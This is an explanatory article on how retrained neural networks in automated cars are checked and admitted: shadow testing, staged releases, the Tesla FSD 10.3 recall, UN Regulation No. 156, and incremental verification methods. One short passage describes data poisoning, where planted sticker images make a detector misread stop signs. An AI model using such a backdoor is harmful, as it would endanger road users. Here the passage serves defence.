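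Americans seem to favour something of this kind. In a Consumer Reports survey, 59% of US adults strongly supported a "vision test" to ensure that automated cars detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human would, and another 20% supported it somewhat. For a car with a separate detector, examiners could score detection and response individually. For an end-to-end car, they might be able to score only the response, unless they also ran tests like the one with the tree.

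The UN group that will work on these questions first meets on 7 December 2026 in The Hague. Its proposed terms of reference call for performance-based, technology-neutral rules, with drafts due by January 2029. A compulsory object list would not fit those terms, but a duty to show by experiment what caused a dangerous failure probably would, because it could apply to a driving system of any design.

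## How retrained parameters are admitted to operation

Manufacturers rarely keep a driving function's first parameters for long. Each time they retrain the network, someone has to decide whether to admit the new parameters. The difficulty of this decision depends on where the learning happens and how much of the model it can change.

### Four things called online learning

In the strict sense, online learning means that a car's network changes its own parameters while the car is driving. In 2018 the British company Wayve used this method to teach a small electric car to follow a lane. The training ran on board, and a safety driver took over whenever the car strayed. In under an hour, the car could follow a short stretch of road. As of 2026, no carmaker is known to sell a car whose braking or steering network learns while driving.

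A toy detector illustrates the danger. It computes a score p from two features:

z = 3s + 2m − 2, and p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here s is 1 if the object has an upright human shape, and m is 1 if it moves. A person standing still scores 0.73, well above SMIRK's threshold of 0.448. If the car brakes for a life-size figure on an advertisement and the driver overrides it, the car's software uses the override as a correction. One training step of size 0.5 lowers the figure's score to 0.57, and a second lowers it to 0.43. A person standing still has the same two features as the figure, so the detector no longer detects that person either. A walking person still scores 0.85, so the driver might not notice the fault for weeks. Engineers call the loss of an earlier skill through later training catastrophic forgetting. Each car would also learn from different streets, so a million cars would soon have a million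 different networks, and a test of one would be weak evidence about the rest.

A car can also learn something but not use it until someone has checked it. Volkswagen's parking assistant with a memory function is the closest familiar example. It records up to 50 metres of the driver's route to a parking space and can repeat the manoeuvre once the driver has saved it. The assistant stores a path rather than network weights, and the only check is the driver's opinion that the manoeuvre went well. For safety-critical networks, learning new weights in the car and holding them back until they are checked is still a research topic. This would prevent unchecked weights from controlling the car, but each car's new weights would need a separate check.

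In 2026, manufacturers usually collect data from many cars, retrain one central model, freeze it and send it to all the cars, so that no car learns individually. *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes Tesla's version, known as the data engine. At a UN meeting in 2021, CLEPA distinguished this fleet-wide learning from continuous learning in individual vehicles, which it said regulators still had to deal with, according to the record for Russia's *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021).

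Bounded calibration is also common in cars on sale. A new Tesla, for example, estimates the exact direction its cameras point during its first few dozen kilometres, because an error of one degree shifts the estimated position of an object 80 metres away by 1.4 metres. Calibration changes only a few numbers, each with a physical meaning and a permitted range. Engineers can test the whole range before release and have the car switch the function off if an angle falls outside it, which they cannot do for 7.5 million weights that may take any value.

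### From a recording to a released file

Admission matters most for centrally retrained models, since one decision affects the whole fleet. No single rule prescribes the full procedure, but a careful manufacturer would follow roughly these steps.

| Step | Evidence | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Collect and screen data | Origin and label of each recording | Doubtful origin, wrong labels, too few examples |
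| Retrain | Log of data, settings and scores | The original fault remains |
| Fix and identify | One file with a unique fingerprint | The tested file differs from the one for release |
| Repeat tests and proofs | Results for this exact file | A missed target or a dangerous new failure |
| Run silently | Disagreements with the active model | A disagreement that is dangerous or unexplained |
| Decide | A named person's reasons | A refusal, or a change the authority must approve first |
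| Sign and install | Record of what each car runs | An invalid signature or unsafe conditions for installing |
| Release in stages | Incident rate in a small group | A rate above a limit set in advance |
| Monitor | Incident rate in the whole fleet | A rising rate or a serious unexplained event |

If a detector often misses people in wheelchairs, the manufacturer first needs recordings of them, but most of what a fleet drives past is irrelevant. Tesla has written more than 200 triggers, which are rules that pick out moments when the network's estimates of an object's position, speed or acceleration look wrong. Another useful trigger would be hard braking by the driver when the network has reported nothing. But triggers depend on a discrepancy, so if the driver and the network both miss someone, the car may record nothing.

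Screening also has to find "poisoned data", examples that someone has planted to teach the network something false. A few hundred pictures might show stop signs with a particular sticker, all labelled as speed limits. The retrained network could pass every ordinary test and still misclassify any stop sign with that sticker. In the UN debate on CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), an expert from OICA, the carmakers' international association, called poisoned data a major issue.

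After training, engineers freeze the candidate parameters and calculate a cryptographic hash of the file, a short fingerprint that in practice changes if even one weight does. Every test report, proof and signature then refers to that hash. Engineers should calculate it from the version that will run in the car, after any compression of the weights.

A retrained model can have a higher average score than the old one and still fail on cases the old one handled. On 10,000 pedestrian images, the old model may find 9,300 people and the new one 9,400. The new model could have found 300 people the old one missed, but missed 200 the old one found. If most of those 200 are children, the release should stop despite the higher score. Engineers therefore have to compare the models image by image. They also have to repeat any proof about the old weights, unless they have a method for reusing it.

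Someone with the power to refuse approval then reviews the results. If that person approves, the manufacturer signs the file with a secret key, and each car checks the signature before installing the file. The signature establishes who released the file and that nobody has altered it since, but it is not evidence that the network is safe.

### Silent testing

In silent testing, also called shadow mode, the candidate model runs in customers' cars on the same camera images as the active model, but its output is only logged. The active model, which uses the old parameters, still drives the car or assists its driver. When the two models disagree, the car can send the recording to the manufacturer, where engineers work out which was right. A bad candidate does no harm at this stage as long as it cannot slow down or disturb the active software.

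A fleet gathers this evidence quickly. If 100,000 cars each drive an hour a day, they produce three million hours in a month. If the candidate never requests emergency braking without good reason in that time, its rate of false braking is below one in a million hours by the 3/p rule. False braking is fairly easy to recognise, because the car drove on and nothing happened. Missed people are harder to count, because if both models miss the same person and the driver calmly steers around them, the log contains no disagreement.

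Silent testing also makes steering errors look smaller than they are, because the candidate doesn't control the car and its errors can't accumulate. If a candidate in control steered slightly too far left, enough to drift ten centimetres a second, the car would be a metre off course after ten seconds. In a silent test, the driver keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the candidate starts from a good position in every image. Silent testing is therefore more informative about a detector than about a planner or an end-to-end model, which also need tests in simulation and on a track where the candidate controls the car.

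Ullrich and colleagues report that Tesla retrains, evaluates and tests its networks before putting them back into shadow mode. They regard a safety argument as essential for moving from silent testing to real operation, and note that Tesla has given no further information about its own. This omission is serious because real operation is when a mistake can first injure someone.

### Small groups first

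Suppose a new fault occurs once in 10,000 hours and each car drives an hour a day. A release to a million cars would cause about 100 failures on the first day. A release to 10,000 cars would cause about one a day, and the manufacturer could stop the release after the first few failures. Small groups do not help with very rare faults. If the fault occurred once in ten million hours, the same 10,000 cars would take nearly three years on average to encounter it.

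Tesla used a staged release when it introduced its supervised driving system in the Netherlands in 2026, according to elektrischeauto.nl. The Dutch authority RDW then increased mandatory reporting from once a year to once a month. In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a parliamentary debate in June, RDW states that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres without any relevant incidents. By the 3/p rule, the rate of such incidents is probably below one in eight million kilometres, though the explanation does not define a relevant incident and drivers were supervising the system. The distance is also far too short to estimate the rate of deaths well.

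If monitoring reveals a fault, the manufacturer can roll back the update by reinstalling the previous file. This works only if the old file is still compatible with the rest of the car's software, which may have changed in the same update. Rolling back also restores the fault that the update was meant to correct, so someone has to judge which fault is worse.

### The withdrawal of FSD Beta 10.3

A release in October 2021 went wrong even though Tesla sent it only to a limited group. Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta was the company's supervised driving system, and selected American owners had early access. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), which the company filed with the American safety agency NHTSA, gives the sequence:

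- Late on Saturday 23 October, Tesla released the new software over the air.
- On Sunday morning, owners began to report false collision warnings and sudden emergency braking. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On affected cars, it switched off the warnings and emergency braking, restored an earlier version, or did both.
- By Sunday evening, engineers had reproduced the fault, found the cause and written a correction, which they tested overnight.
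- On Monday morning, Tesla began sending out the corrected version and switching the safety functions back on.
- On Tuesday, it decided to issue a formal recall.

Claims Journal (2021) identifies the withdrawn software as version 10.3. The recall covered 11,728 cars. Tesla had received 39 reports that were or might be related, and it knew of no crashes or injuries.

The recall report attributes the fault to a communication failure between two chips, not to the networks' parameters. When a car woke from a parked mode in which one chip had been asleep, the video networks on that chip ran less consistently than they should and could report negative velocities for other vehicles. Suppose a car follows another 40 metres ahead, both travelling at 30 m/s. The closing speed is zero, so there is no danger. If the network reports that the vehicle ahead is moving backwards at 5 m/s, the calculated closing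 speed becomes 35 m/s and the calculated time to collision drops to 1.1 seconds. An emergency braking system that relies on this figure will brake hard in front of any vehicle behind.

Repeating every image test on the same weights, or proving a property of the network, could have missed this fault. Silent testing of new weights would also have missed it if the rest of the software had stayed the same. Finding it required testing the whole release on the actual hardware, including in a car that had just woken from a parked mode. Admission therefore has to cover the combination of parameters, software and hardware, even when the manufacturer thinks of an update as only a new network.

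Releasing the software to a smaller group first would have helped, as long as the group was not too small. The 39 reports amount to about one for every 300 cars. At that rate, a group of 100 cars would have had a 72% chance of producing no report over the same period, compared with 4% for a group of 1,000. Releasing to 1,000 cars on a weekday morning would probably have revealed the fault while more than 10,000 others still had the old software.

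Some faults pass every step because the software does what its developers intended. In October 2020, Tesla gave FSD Beta a "rolling stop" function, which let cars pass some stop signs slowly without halting. Tesla decided to disable it only in January 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA, according to the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*. A regression test would have confirmed that the function still worked, so only someone who asked whether the car should behave this way could have stopped it.

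In both cases, the American authority, NHTSA, became involved after the release. Manufacturers in the United States can release updates without prior approval (Electrek, 2026). However, according to InsideEVs, NHTSA insists that they issue a recall notice with any over-the-air update that corrects an unreasonable safety risk.

### UN Regulation No. 156

Countries that use type approval have a common rule for software updates, *UN Regulation No 156* from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It entered into force on 22 January 2021. It also covers updates that a workshop installs by cable, as the software company itemis points out.

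According to RDW's *Software updates*, the regulation first requires the manufacturer to set up a software update management system, which means documented procedures for developing, checking and delivering updates. RDW or a technical service it designates audits these procedures. If they comply, RDW issues a certificate for at most three years, which it can withdraw early. The manufacturer can then apply for approval of the vehicle type.

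The vehicle must also protect updates against tampering and have enough power to complete an installation. If an installation fails, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state.

The manufacturer must assess and record whether each update affects an approved system, adds or changes functions, or interferes with anything else the car needs for safe operation. The manufacturer can decide on its own to release an update that does not affect the approval. If an update does affect the approval, the manufacturer must apply to the authority for an extension or a new approval.

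The RXSWIN helps authorities track vehicle software. UL, a testing company, describes it as a number that the manufacturer defines to represent the software relevant to type approval. Unlike a hash, it does not identify one exact file, so the manufacturer must keep a list of the software versions it covers. A 2026 paper on interpreting UNECE's *UN R156* states that updating registered cars requires an RXSWIN for every regulation whose approval the manufacturer assesses in the process. A single network can therefore require more than one RXSWIN. For example, if emergency braking and lane keeping share a camera network, retraining it to find wheelchairs could also change how it detects lane markings, so the manufacturer has to consider both approvals.

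Approval of the update may still not settle whether cars already sold are allowed to receive it, because type approval covers vehicles as they leave the factory, while national registration law governs cars in use. In slides for the carmaker Stellantis, Zastrow (2021) listed harmonising these national laws as an open point.

#### When a change needs no new approval

Engineers could disagree about whether a retrained detector is a new function or maintenance. Its score may change on every image, while the braking system's documented characteristics, such as speed range and braking force, stay the same. The regulation leaves the first judgement to the manufacturer, which has an interest in choosing the easier classification, though auditors can examine its records.

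Changes to Tesla's system in November 2026 give some idea of what an authority will accept under an existing approval. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce how far the system may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%. Where the limit is 50 km/h, the maximum falls from 75 to 55 km/h. The setting also returns to zero at every start, and the system has been renamed Tesla Assisted Driving. According to *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, RDW found no negative effect on the way the car drives and no unintended effects. It concluded that the existing approval still applied without amendment, and it informed the nine other EU countries that rely on that approval.

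*Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that RDW approved further restrictions on 16 November, including a requirement to keep hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. Restrictions of this kind are easy to assess, since a lower speed limit is clearly safer in most situations. A new set of weights is harder to assess, because RDW could not have told which of two parameter files was more cautious by looking at them.

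### Freezing and the proposed ban

The UN working party on automated vehicles has discussed this problem since at least 2021, and its members largely agree that new AI software should be checked before deployment. In September 2022, the expert from OICA supported requiring approval under Regulation No. 156 before any new version of AI software relevant to type approval is deployed, according to the record for UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). An expert from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, wanted such software frozen and tested first. The American expert, however, questioned whether AI needed regulation at all.

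The industry's 2023 paper described much the same practice of developing, testing, freezing and deploying. France welcomed the principle that developers should validate software and then freeze it, and pointed out that it is hard to assess a technology that changes over time and does not always behave the same way under the same conditions. The carmakers took the same side, although they would gain most from looser rules. Freezing also protects them, because after a crash they can establish exactly which software was running.

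The ITU expert went further and advised the working party to consider a general ban on online learning in automotive products. A ban seems justified for a network that changes how it makes braking decisions, until someone can check each change before it takes effect. But a ban worded to cover every feature that learns from driving would include camera alignment, and a car that could not correct a crooked camera would be less safe. The expert also warned that updated map data can impair driving systems. A ban on online learning would not prevent this, because a wrong speed limit in a map can change a car's behaviour even if its parameters are frozen.

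In June 2024, the UN's vehicle forum adopted UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). It recommends validating AI systems before deployment and states that software updates to AI functions must not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification. The document contains no ban. It began as a draft resolution, but the working party retitled it as guidance to reflect its level of maturity. A manufacturer and a critic could disagree about whether an update is significant because they use different measures. For example, if a retrained detector finds 300 pedestrians it previously missed and misses 200 it previously found in a test of 10,000, its detection rate rises by one percentage point, but its result changes for 5% of the pedestrians.

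A separate UN group on AI, with co-chairs from Britain, Japan and the United States, is working on a fuller text. It produced its first consolidated draft in spring 2026, according to UNECE's *AI informal group status report to GRVA* (2026). In June, the group limited the examples to driving functions and received another year to finish, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A new version from August covers the risks in specification, training, data management, verification and operation, and collects ways of managing them from ISO/PAS 8800, Regulation No. 156 and other standards, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The group plans to submit a formal document in June 2027. The text is a reference document, so it may help authorities ask better questions, but it will probably not specify which retrained models need approval.

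### Auditing the manufacturer's process

The Netherlands presented a different solution to the group in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, manufacturers would need an "AI management system" alongside their existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. The new system would cover data, model development, verification and validation, change control, and monitoring in use. One stated benefit is that authorities would not have to repeat approvals for model updates or devise AI tests for each product.

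This extends an idea already present in Regulation No. 156, under which a manufacturer with audited procedures decides which updates to submit. The practical case for it is strong because a full assessment takes so long. RDW spent more than 18 months assessing Tesla's system and conducted over 1,000 test runs itself. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) reports that the approval involved more than 400 individual compliance requirements. If Tesla produced a new model every month and the authority repeated the whole assessment for each one, Tesla would be on its nineteenth model by the time the authority finished assessing the first.

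An audit can establish that a manufacturer screens its data, checks for lost skills and has someone who can refuse a release, but not that a particular file is safe. In the case of the 2021 withdrawal, the company released a fault on Saturday night even though it evidently had capable procedures, since its engineers were able to find the fault, correct it and test the fix within about a day and a half.

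Auditors also need independence. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) reports that emails obtained by Reuters show Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a bill of €365,000. That bill comes to about nine euros for each of the 40,000 Dutch cars, which is not much for an outside check on a system that steers. The emails do not establish that RDW gave in. But if an audit replaced later approvals, a manufacturer would have even more reason to press for a lenient audit.

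Other countries may also hesitate over the Dutch proposal, because a country that accepted another's audit would in effect accept models that neither authority had examined. GlobalAutoRegs reports from a 2026 meeting that several delegations have opposed automatic mutual recognition of certificates for management systems.

The proposal would be easier to defend with some limits. Manufacturers could decide for themselves when to release retrained models, as long as the function and the roads and speeds it is used at stayed the same. The authority could run unpublished tests on a sample of these releases and halt any that failed. An update that let the car drive on new kinds of road would still need approval first. These limits would also fit the 2024 guidance better than a blanket exemption from re-approval.

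### What waiting costs

Freezing keeps old evidence valid, but it also keeps every known fault. If a manufacturer already has a detector that finds people in wheelchairs, each month of checking is another month in which its cars may hit them. Longer checking prevents more harm than it causes if

q · r · t > h · T

- q is the probability that the update contains a new fault which the extra checking would find
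- r is the harm that this fault would cause per month
- t is the number of months before the manufacturer would notice and withdraw it
- h is the harm per month from the known fault
- T is the number of months of extra checking

Suppose the known fault injures one person a month and the extra checking takes three months, so three people are injured during the delay. If there is a 2% chance of a new fault that would injure 50 people in the month before it is withdrawn, the checking prevents only one injury on average. If the new fault would injure 200, the checking prevents four on average, and the delay is justified. Fleet size makes little difference, because injuries from both faults grow with the number of cars.

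Releasing in stages changes the result much more. If the first group is a twentieth of the fleet and the fault shows up there, injuries fall from 200 to ten and the expected harm falls from four to 0.2. Three months of extra checking would then be hard to justify. But a small group reveals only faults that occur often enough to show up in it, so long checks before release are most justified for rare fatal failures and for failures that affect many cars on the same day.

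Nobody knows q precisely, but a manufacturer could estimate it from how many of its past updates it had to withdraw. The count would also have to include updates whose faults were discovered much later, such as the rolling stop, which stayed in use for 15 months.

Instead of rushing out an update or leaving a known fault in use, a manufacturer can restrict the function while it checks the new parameters, as Waymo did when it stopped driving on freeways. For a driverless taxi, this mostly means lost revenue and longer journeys. The choice is harder for emergency braking, because switching it off to prevent false braking also removes the protection when a collision is imminent. Tesla accepted that risk for about a day in October 2021 on some of its cars.

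## Checking a retrained model without starting again

Retraining a pedestrian detector on a few thousand new images may change each of its 7.5 million weights by less than 1%, but the effect on its output can be larger, so we can't assume that most of the old evidence still applies. The detector uses the same weights for every image, so a change that improves detection in one kind of image alters the calculation for all the others. Small changes can also build up from layer to layer. If a signal passes through 20 layers, and each multiplies it by a weight that has risen by 1%, it comes out 22% stronger than before.

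When a score is close to the threshold, even a tiny change can alter whether a person is detected. With SMIRK's threshold of 0.448, a person who scored 0.450 before retraining and 0.447 afterwards goes from detected to missed. Nobody can tell from the weights which images are this close to the threshold. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers may be unable to predict the effect of even small changes to the training data. Current practice is therefore to assess the retrained model in full and write a new safety case. A method that takes less work has to establish which parts of the old evidence still hold.

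### Better on average, worse for some people

Suppose the old detector misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrian images and the retrained one misses 80. The miss rate has fallen from 1% to 0.8%, but comparing the results image by image may reveal pedestrians that the old detector found and the retrained one misses.

| | New model finds | New model misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model finds | 9,870 | 30 | 9,900 |
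| Old model misses | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 9,920 | 80 | 10,000 |

The new model corrects 50 mistakes and makes 30 that the old one did not. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would occur only about 3% of the time, so the average improvement is probably real, though it does not help the people in the 30 images that only the new model gets wrong.

New misses are often spread unevenly. Suppose 200 of the images show someone pushing a bicycle. The old model missed four of them, and the new one misses the same four and another 20. The miss rate for this group has risen from 2% to 12%, while the overall rate has improved. A manufacturer can guard against this by setting a separate miss-rate limit for each important group, but it has to identify those groups first.

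A rule against any new miss would block almost every retrained model and leave the 50 old mistakes in place. It makes more sense for engineers to look at all 30 images, which takes an afternoon at most, and replay the recordings they come from. A single miss at a distance rarely matters, but if the new model misses the same person for two seconds at close range, the release should stop.

The comparison also covers only the images in the test. Even if there had been no new misses, the 3/p rule would only put the rate of new misses below 0.03% with 95% confidence. Over ten million similar images, the new model could still miss up to 3,000 people whom the old model would have found.

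### A range of safe parameters

A proof can do better if it covers the new parameters in advance. The toy steering network from the earlier proof has two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and the lane offset x lies between −1 and 1. Suppose retraining can change the weights in its last layer:

y = a·h₁ + b·h₂

The old network had a = b = 1, and its steering demand y had to stay at or below 1.5 degrees. Splitting the offsets at zero works as before:

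- for x from 0 to 1, h₂ is 0 and y = a·x, which never exceeds 1.5 if a ≤ 1.5
- for x from −1 to 0, h₁ is 0 and y = b·(−x), which never exceeds 1.5 if b ≤ 1.5

This proves the limit for every pair of weights in which neither exceeds 1.5. If retraining produces a = 1.3 and b = 0.9, engineers can admit the new pair for this property by comparing each weight with 1.5, without running a verifier. If retraining produces a = 1.6, they have to refuse the pair, because the demand reaches 1.6 degrees at x = 1.

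The range excludes only parameters that violate the property it was derived from, so it still includes the old pair, which steers the wrong way on the left of the lane. Requiring the network to steer towards the centre from both sides, by at most 1.5 degrees, gives the range 0 < a ≤ 1.5 and −1.5 ≤ b < 0, which excludes that pair.

A computer would take well under a second to check that a large network's 7.5 million weights lie within their limits, but finding those limits is hard. If retraining can also change a positive weight c in the first layer, so that h₁ = max(0, c·x), the condition for offsets to the right becomes a·c ≤ 1.5. Engineers could allow a up to 1 and c up to 1.5, or a up to 1.5 and c up to 1, but no pair of separate limits includes every safe combination. In a deep network, the output depends on products of weights from many layers, and changing the weights also changes which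 ReLUs are active. A verifier has to treat millions of weights as unknown, as well as the image.

### Reusing the ranges from an old proof

A less ambitious approach is to wait for the new weights and reuse parts of the old proof. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, did this with the ranges that a verifier calculates for each layer. The old proof established that the inputs lead to values in a set S₁ after the first layer, that values in S₁ lead to values in S₂ after the next, and so on until the output, which is safe. For the retrained network, engineers check each new layer separately:

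for every value s in Sᵢ, the new layer i + 1 gives a value in Sᵢ₊₁

If this holds for every layer, including the step from the input and the step to the output, the old safety property holds for the new network. Each check involves only one layer, and all the checks can run at the same time.

The method can work because the old ranges are usually too wide. In one of Cheng and Yan's examples, interval arithmetic limits a unit's output to 12. Raising the maximum of both inputs from 1 to 1.1 raises this limit to 12.4, so the old proof seems to fail. But an exact calculation shows that the output never exceeds 6.2, well within the old range. If a layer does exceed its old range, engineers can widen that range and recompute the ranges of later layers until one fits inside its old range. If none does, they have to verify the whole network again.

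Cheng and Yan also reused Lipschitz constants. A network's Lipschitz constant ℓ limits how fast its output can change:

|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ ℓ·|x₁ − x₂|

Suppose ℓ is 100, the old proof put the output between 1 and 8, and any output between −10 and 10 is safe. If new inputs are at most 0.02 away from the ones the proof covered, the output can move by at most 2. It therefore stays between −1 and 10, so the larger set of inputs is safe too. This helps when cars encounter inputs slightly outside the verified range. It doesn't cover retraining, because engineers would have to recalculate ℓ for the new weights.

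They tested the approach on a one-tenth-scale model car whose network used a camera image to choose the next point to steer towards. They fine-tuned the network four times in a row and verified the new version each time.

| Version | Time after fine-tuning, as a share of the original | Time after widening the input range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.52% | 5.27% |
| 2 | 4.19% | 0.72% |
| 3 | 4.68% | 0.16% |
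| 4 | 8.52% | 1.34% |

The savings are large, but the figures for fine-tuning count only the longest of the parallel checks, so the total computing effort was higher. The proof also left out the convolutional layers, which process the image itself and which Cheng and Yan kept fixed during fine-tuning. It showed that the last few layers behave safely within the range of values that the convolutional layers had produced on recorded images, plus a buffer. It did not show which camera images produce values within that range.

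Later researchers turned stored ranges into templates. A template is a range at some layer from which a verifier has already proved the rest of the way to a correct answer. If a new question leads to values inside the template, the verifier can stop there. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, examined when this pays. With L layers, a template at layer k and a share ρ of questions that fit inside it, the speed-up is roughly

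1 / (1 + overhead − ρ·(L − k)/L)

In a seven-layer network with a template at the second layer and an overhead of 5%, verification is 1.44 times as fast if half of the questions fit the template, but slightly slower than without templates if only 5% fit. The share that fits varies widely with how developers trained the network. A template has to allow for every ReLU whose state is uncertain in any of the questions it covers, and too many of these make it too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues wrote a program that estimates the benefit from a small sample and leaves templates out if they won't help. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier template method. This modest gain applies to many questions about one network, and retraining adds another reason for the old ranges not to fit.

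### Reusing the list of cases

Branch-and-bound verifiers spend much of their time finding out which ReLUs are worth splitting. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) save the tree of splits from the old network and use it to start the proof for the new one.

In the paper's worked example, the original proof needs nine calculations of bounds. Four are inconclusive and lead to further splits, and the other five prove the final cases. For the retrained network, the tool IVAN can go straight to those five cases. It can also remove a split that barely improved the bounds in the old proof, which leaves three cases, all of which it proves.

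Reusing the old tree can't produce a false proof, however much the weights have changed, because its cases cover every possible combination of ReLU states and the verifier still has to prove each one for the new network. If the tree is unsuitable for the new network, verification may take longer.

IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as starting again on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on the aircraft networks. In its best result, it solved a problem in 1.7 seconds instead of 75.5. Ugare and colleagues ran these tests on networks whose weights they had stored with fewer digits, a milder change than training on new data. They also changed every weight at random to see when the old tree stops being useful.

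| Random change to each weight | Speed-up on five image networks |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.29 to 1.97 |
| 5% | 0.57 to 1.57 |
| 10% | 0.57 to 1.05 |

A value below 1 means starting again would have been faster, as it would have been for four of the five networks at the 10% change. Ugare and colleagues consider even the 2% change larger overall than the changes from ordinary fine-tuning, so the method may suit small updates well. They did not test the method on a driving network.

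For changes to the last layer alone, they also prove how far the weights can move before the old tree might no longer be enough. In the steering network, if retraining changes a by e₁ and b by e₂, the output changes by e₁h₁ + e₂h₂. This is at most the length of the change, √(e₁² + e₂²), times the length of (h₁, h₂), which is at most 1 here. The old output never exceeded 1 and the limit is 1.5, so any change with a length of up to 0.5 is safe. Moving to a = b = 1.3 is a change of length 0.42, which is within the bound. The pair a = 1, b = −1 is also safe and steers far better, but it fails this test because the change has length 2. This kind of bound is easy to calculate, but many good updates exceed it.

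*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor to IVAN that uses the old tree to predict which cases are most likely to contain a counterexample and checks those first. On 1,445 problems from 15 compressed networks, it was clearly faster than IVAN when the new network violated the property and about as fast when it did not. This would help a manufacturer with many candidate models reject the bad ones quickly.

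Reusing the answers from an old proof is riskier than reusing its cases. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that saves combinations of ReLU states the verifier has found impossible. In the steering network, for example, h₁ and h₂ can never both be positive. The saved combinations made later proofs up to 1.9 times as fast, but only for narrower questions about the same weights. If retraining shifts the first layer slightly, so that h₂ = max(0, 0.1 − x), both units are positive at x = 0.05, and a verifier that still relied on the old result could miss a counterexample. After the first proof about the new network is complete, the method can still speed up later proofs about that network.

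### Bounding the difference between two networks

Engineers can also skip the old proof's details and show that the new network gives almost the same output as the old one. If the old output stays at least 0.5 below its limit and the new output never differs from it by more than 0.1, the new network is safe too.

Comparing the two networks' separate ranges seldom achieves this. Suppose the steering network's weights change from a = b = 1 to a = 1.1 and b = 0.9. Interval arithmetic puts both the old and the new output between 0 and 2, so as far as these ranges show, they could differ by 2. Subtracting the formulas first gives

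new y − old y = 0.1·h₁ − 0.1·h₂

which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Differential verification, which Paulsen and colleagues introduced in 2020, applies this idea to deep networks. It runs through both networks together and calculates bounds on the difference at every layer.

In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) improved the bounds and tested their tool, VeryDiff, on pruned networks, which have had some of their weights removed. Some of these networks had also been trained further. The comparison below is with the 2024 version of α,β-CROWN.

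| Networks | Property | Proofs by VeryDiff | Proofs by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Outputs almost equal | 150 | 121 |
| Handwritten digits | Outputs almost equal | 352 | 175 |
| Particle physics | Same class where the old network is confident | 77 | 18 |

On the aircraft-network problems that both tools solved, VeryDiff was typically about 15 times as fast. It found fewer counterexamples for the digit networks, 62 compared with the other tool's 110.

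The method doesn't help to prove that two networks always choose the same class. If the old network scores a sign at 5.01 for "stop" and 5.00 for "speed limit", almost any change can reverse the order. Teuber and colleagues therefore require agreement only where the old network's confidence is at least some value δ. In that case its top score leads every other score by at least

ln(δ / (1 − δ))

With δ = 0.9, the lead is at least 2.2. If retraining changes the difference between any two scores by less than 2.2, the new network chooses the same class.

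This property is sensible for a compressed network, which is supposed to behave like the original, but it suits retraining less well. A detector retrained to find people in wheelchairs has to differ from the old one on some images, and equivalence would also require it to repeat the old one's confident mistakes. Engineers would like to prove that the detector has changed only on images with wheelchairs, but no one has a formula for identifying those images. A guarantee that starts at 90% confidence also leaves out low-confidence detections, and SMIRK relies on scores as low as 0.448.

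### Keeping an update inside a certified region

The range a ≤ 1.5, b ≤ 1.5 has an equivalent for larger networks. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, call it a locally invariant domain. It is a connected region T around the current parameters such that

for every θ in T, the expected error of the network with parameters θ is at most δ

Finding the largest such region exactly would take too much computation, so the program looks for a large box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. It widens the box step by step, using interval arithmetic to calculate the worst error that any weights in the box could produce on a set of examples. When this error gets too high, the program pulls the limits back. Calculating the bounds takes at most four times as long as running the network normally.

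Developers can then train on any data. If a new weight falls outside its limits, they move it to the nearest permitted value. In the steering example, a = 1.6 would become 1.5. The guarantee doesn't depend on the new data, so it holds even if someone has poisoned some of it. But it protects only performance on the kinds of example used to calculate the box. If none of those shows a stop sign with a sticker, an attacker may still be able to train the network to misread one.

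The guarantee in the experiments was for average accuracy, which can still hide regressions. A region that keeps the miss rate at or below 1% would admit the detector with 80 misses, including the 30 new ones. The average is also estimated from a sample. With 10,000 examples not used to choose the box, Hoeffding's inequality allows the true error rate to be about 1.2 percentage points higher than the measured rate at 95% confidence, which is more than the whole miss rate in that example.

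The bounds also soon become useless as networks get deeper. If each weight in a chain of 20 layers may rise by 10%, the signal can become 6.7 times as strong. The program therefore allows almost no change in the early layers. In the test with ResNet18, a common image network, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues retrained only the last layer after the initial task.

A large box may still not allow the weight changes that a new task needs. In one test on handwritten digits, a network confined to an ordinary box reached only 20% accuracy on its next task. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers fixed 82.5% of the weights, using some data from that task to choose which ones to leave free. A carmaker that already has its wheelchair images could use them to make the same choice. The experiments covered small images and text classifiers, so it is not yet known whether a useful box exists for a detector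 in a car.

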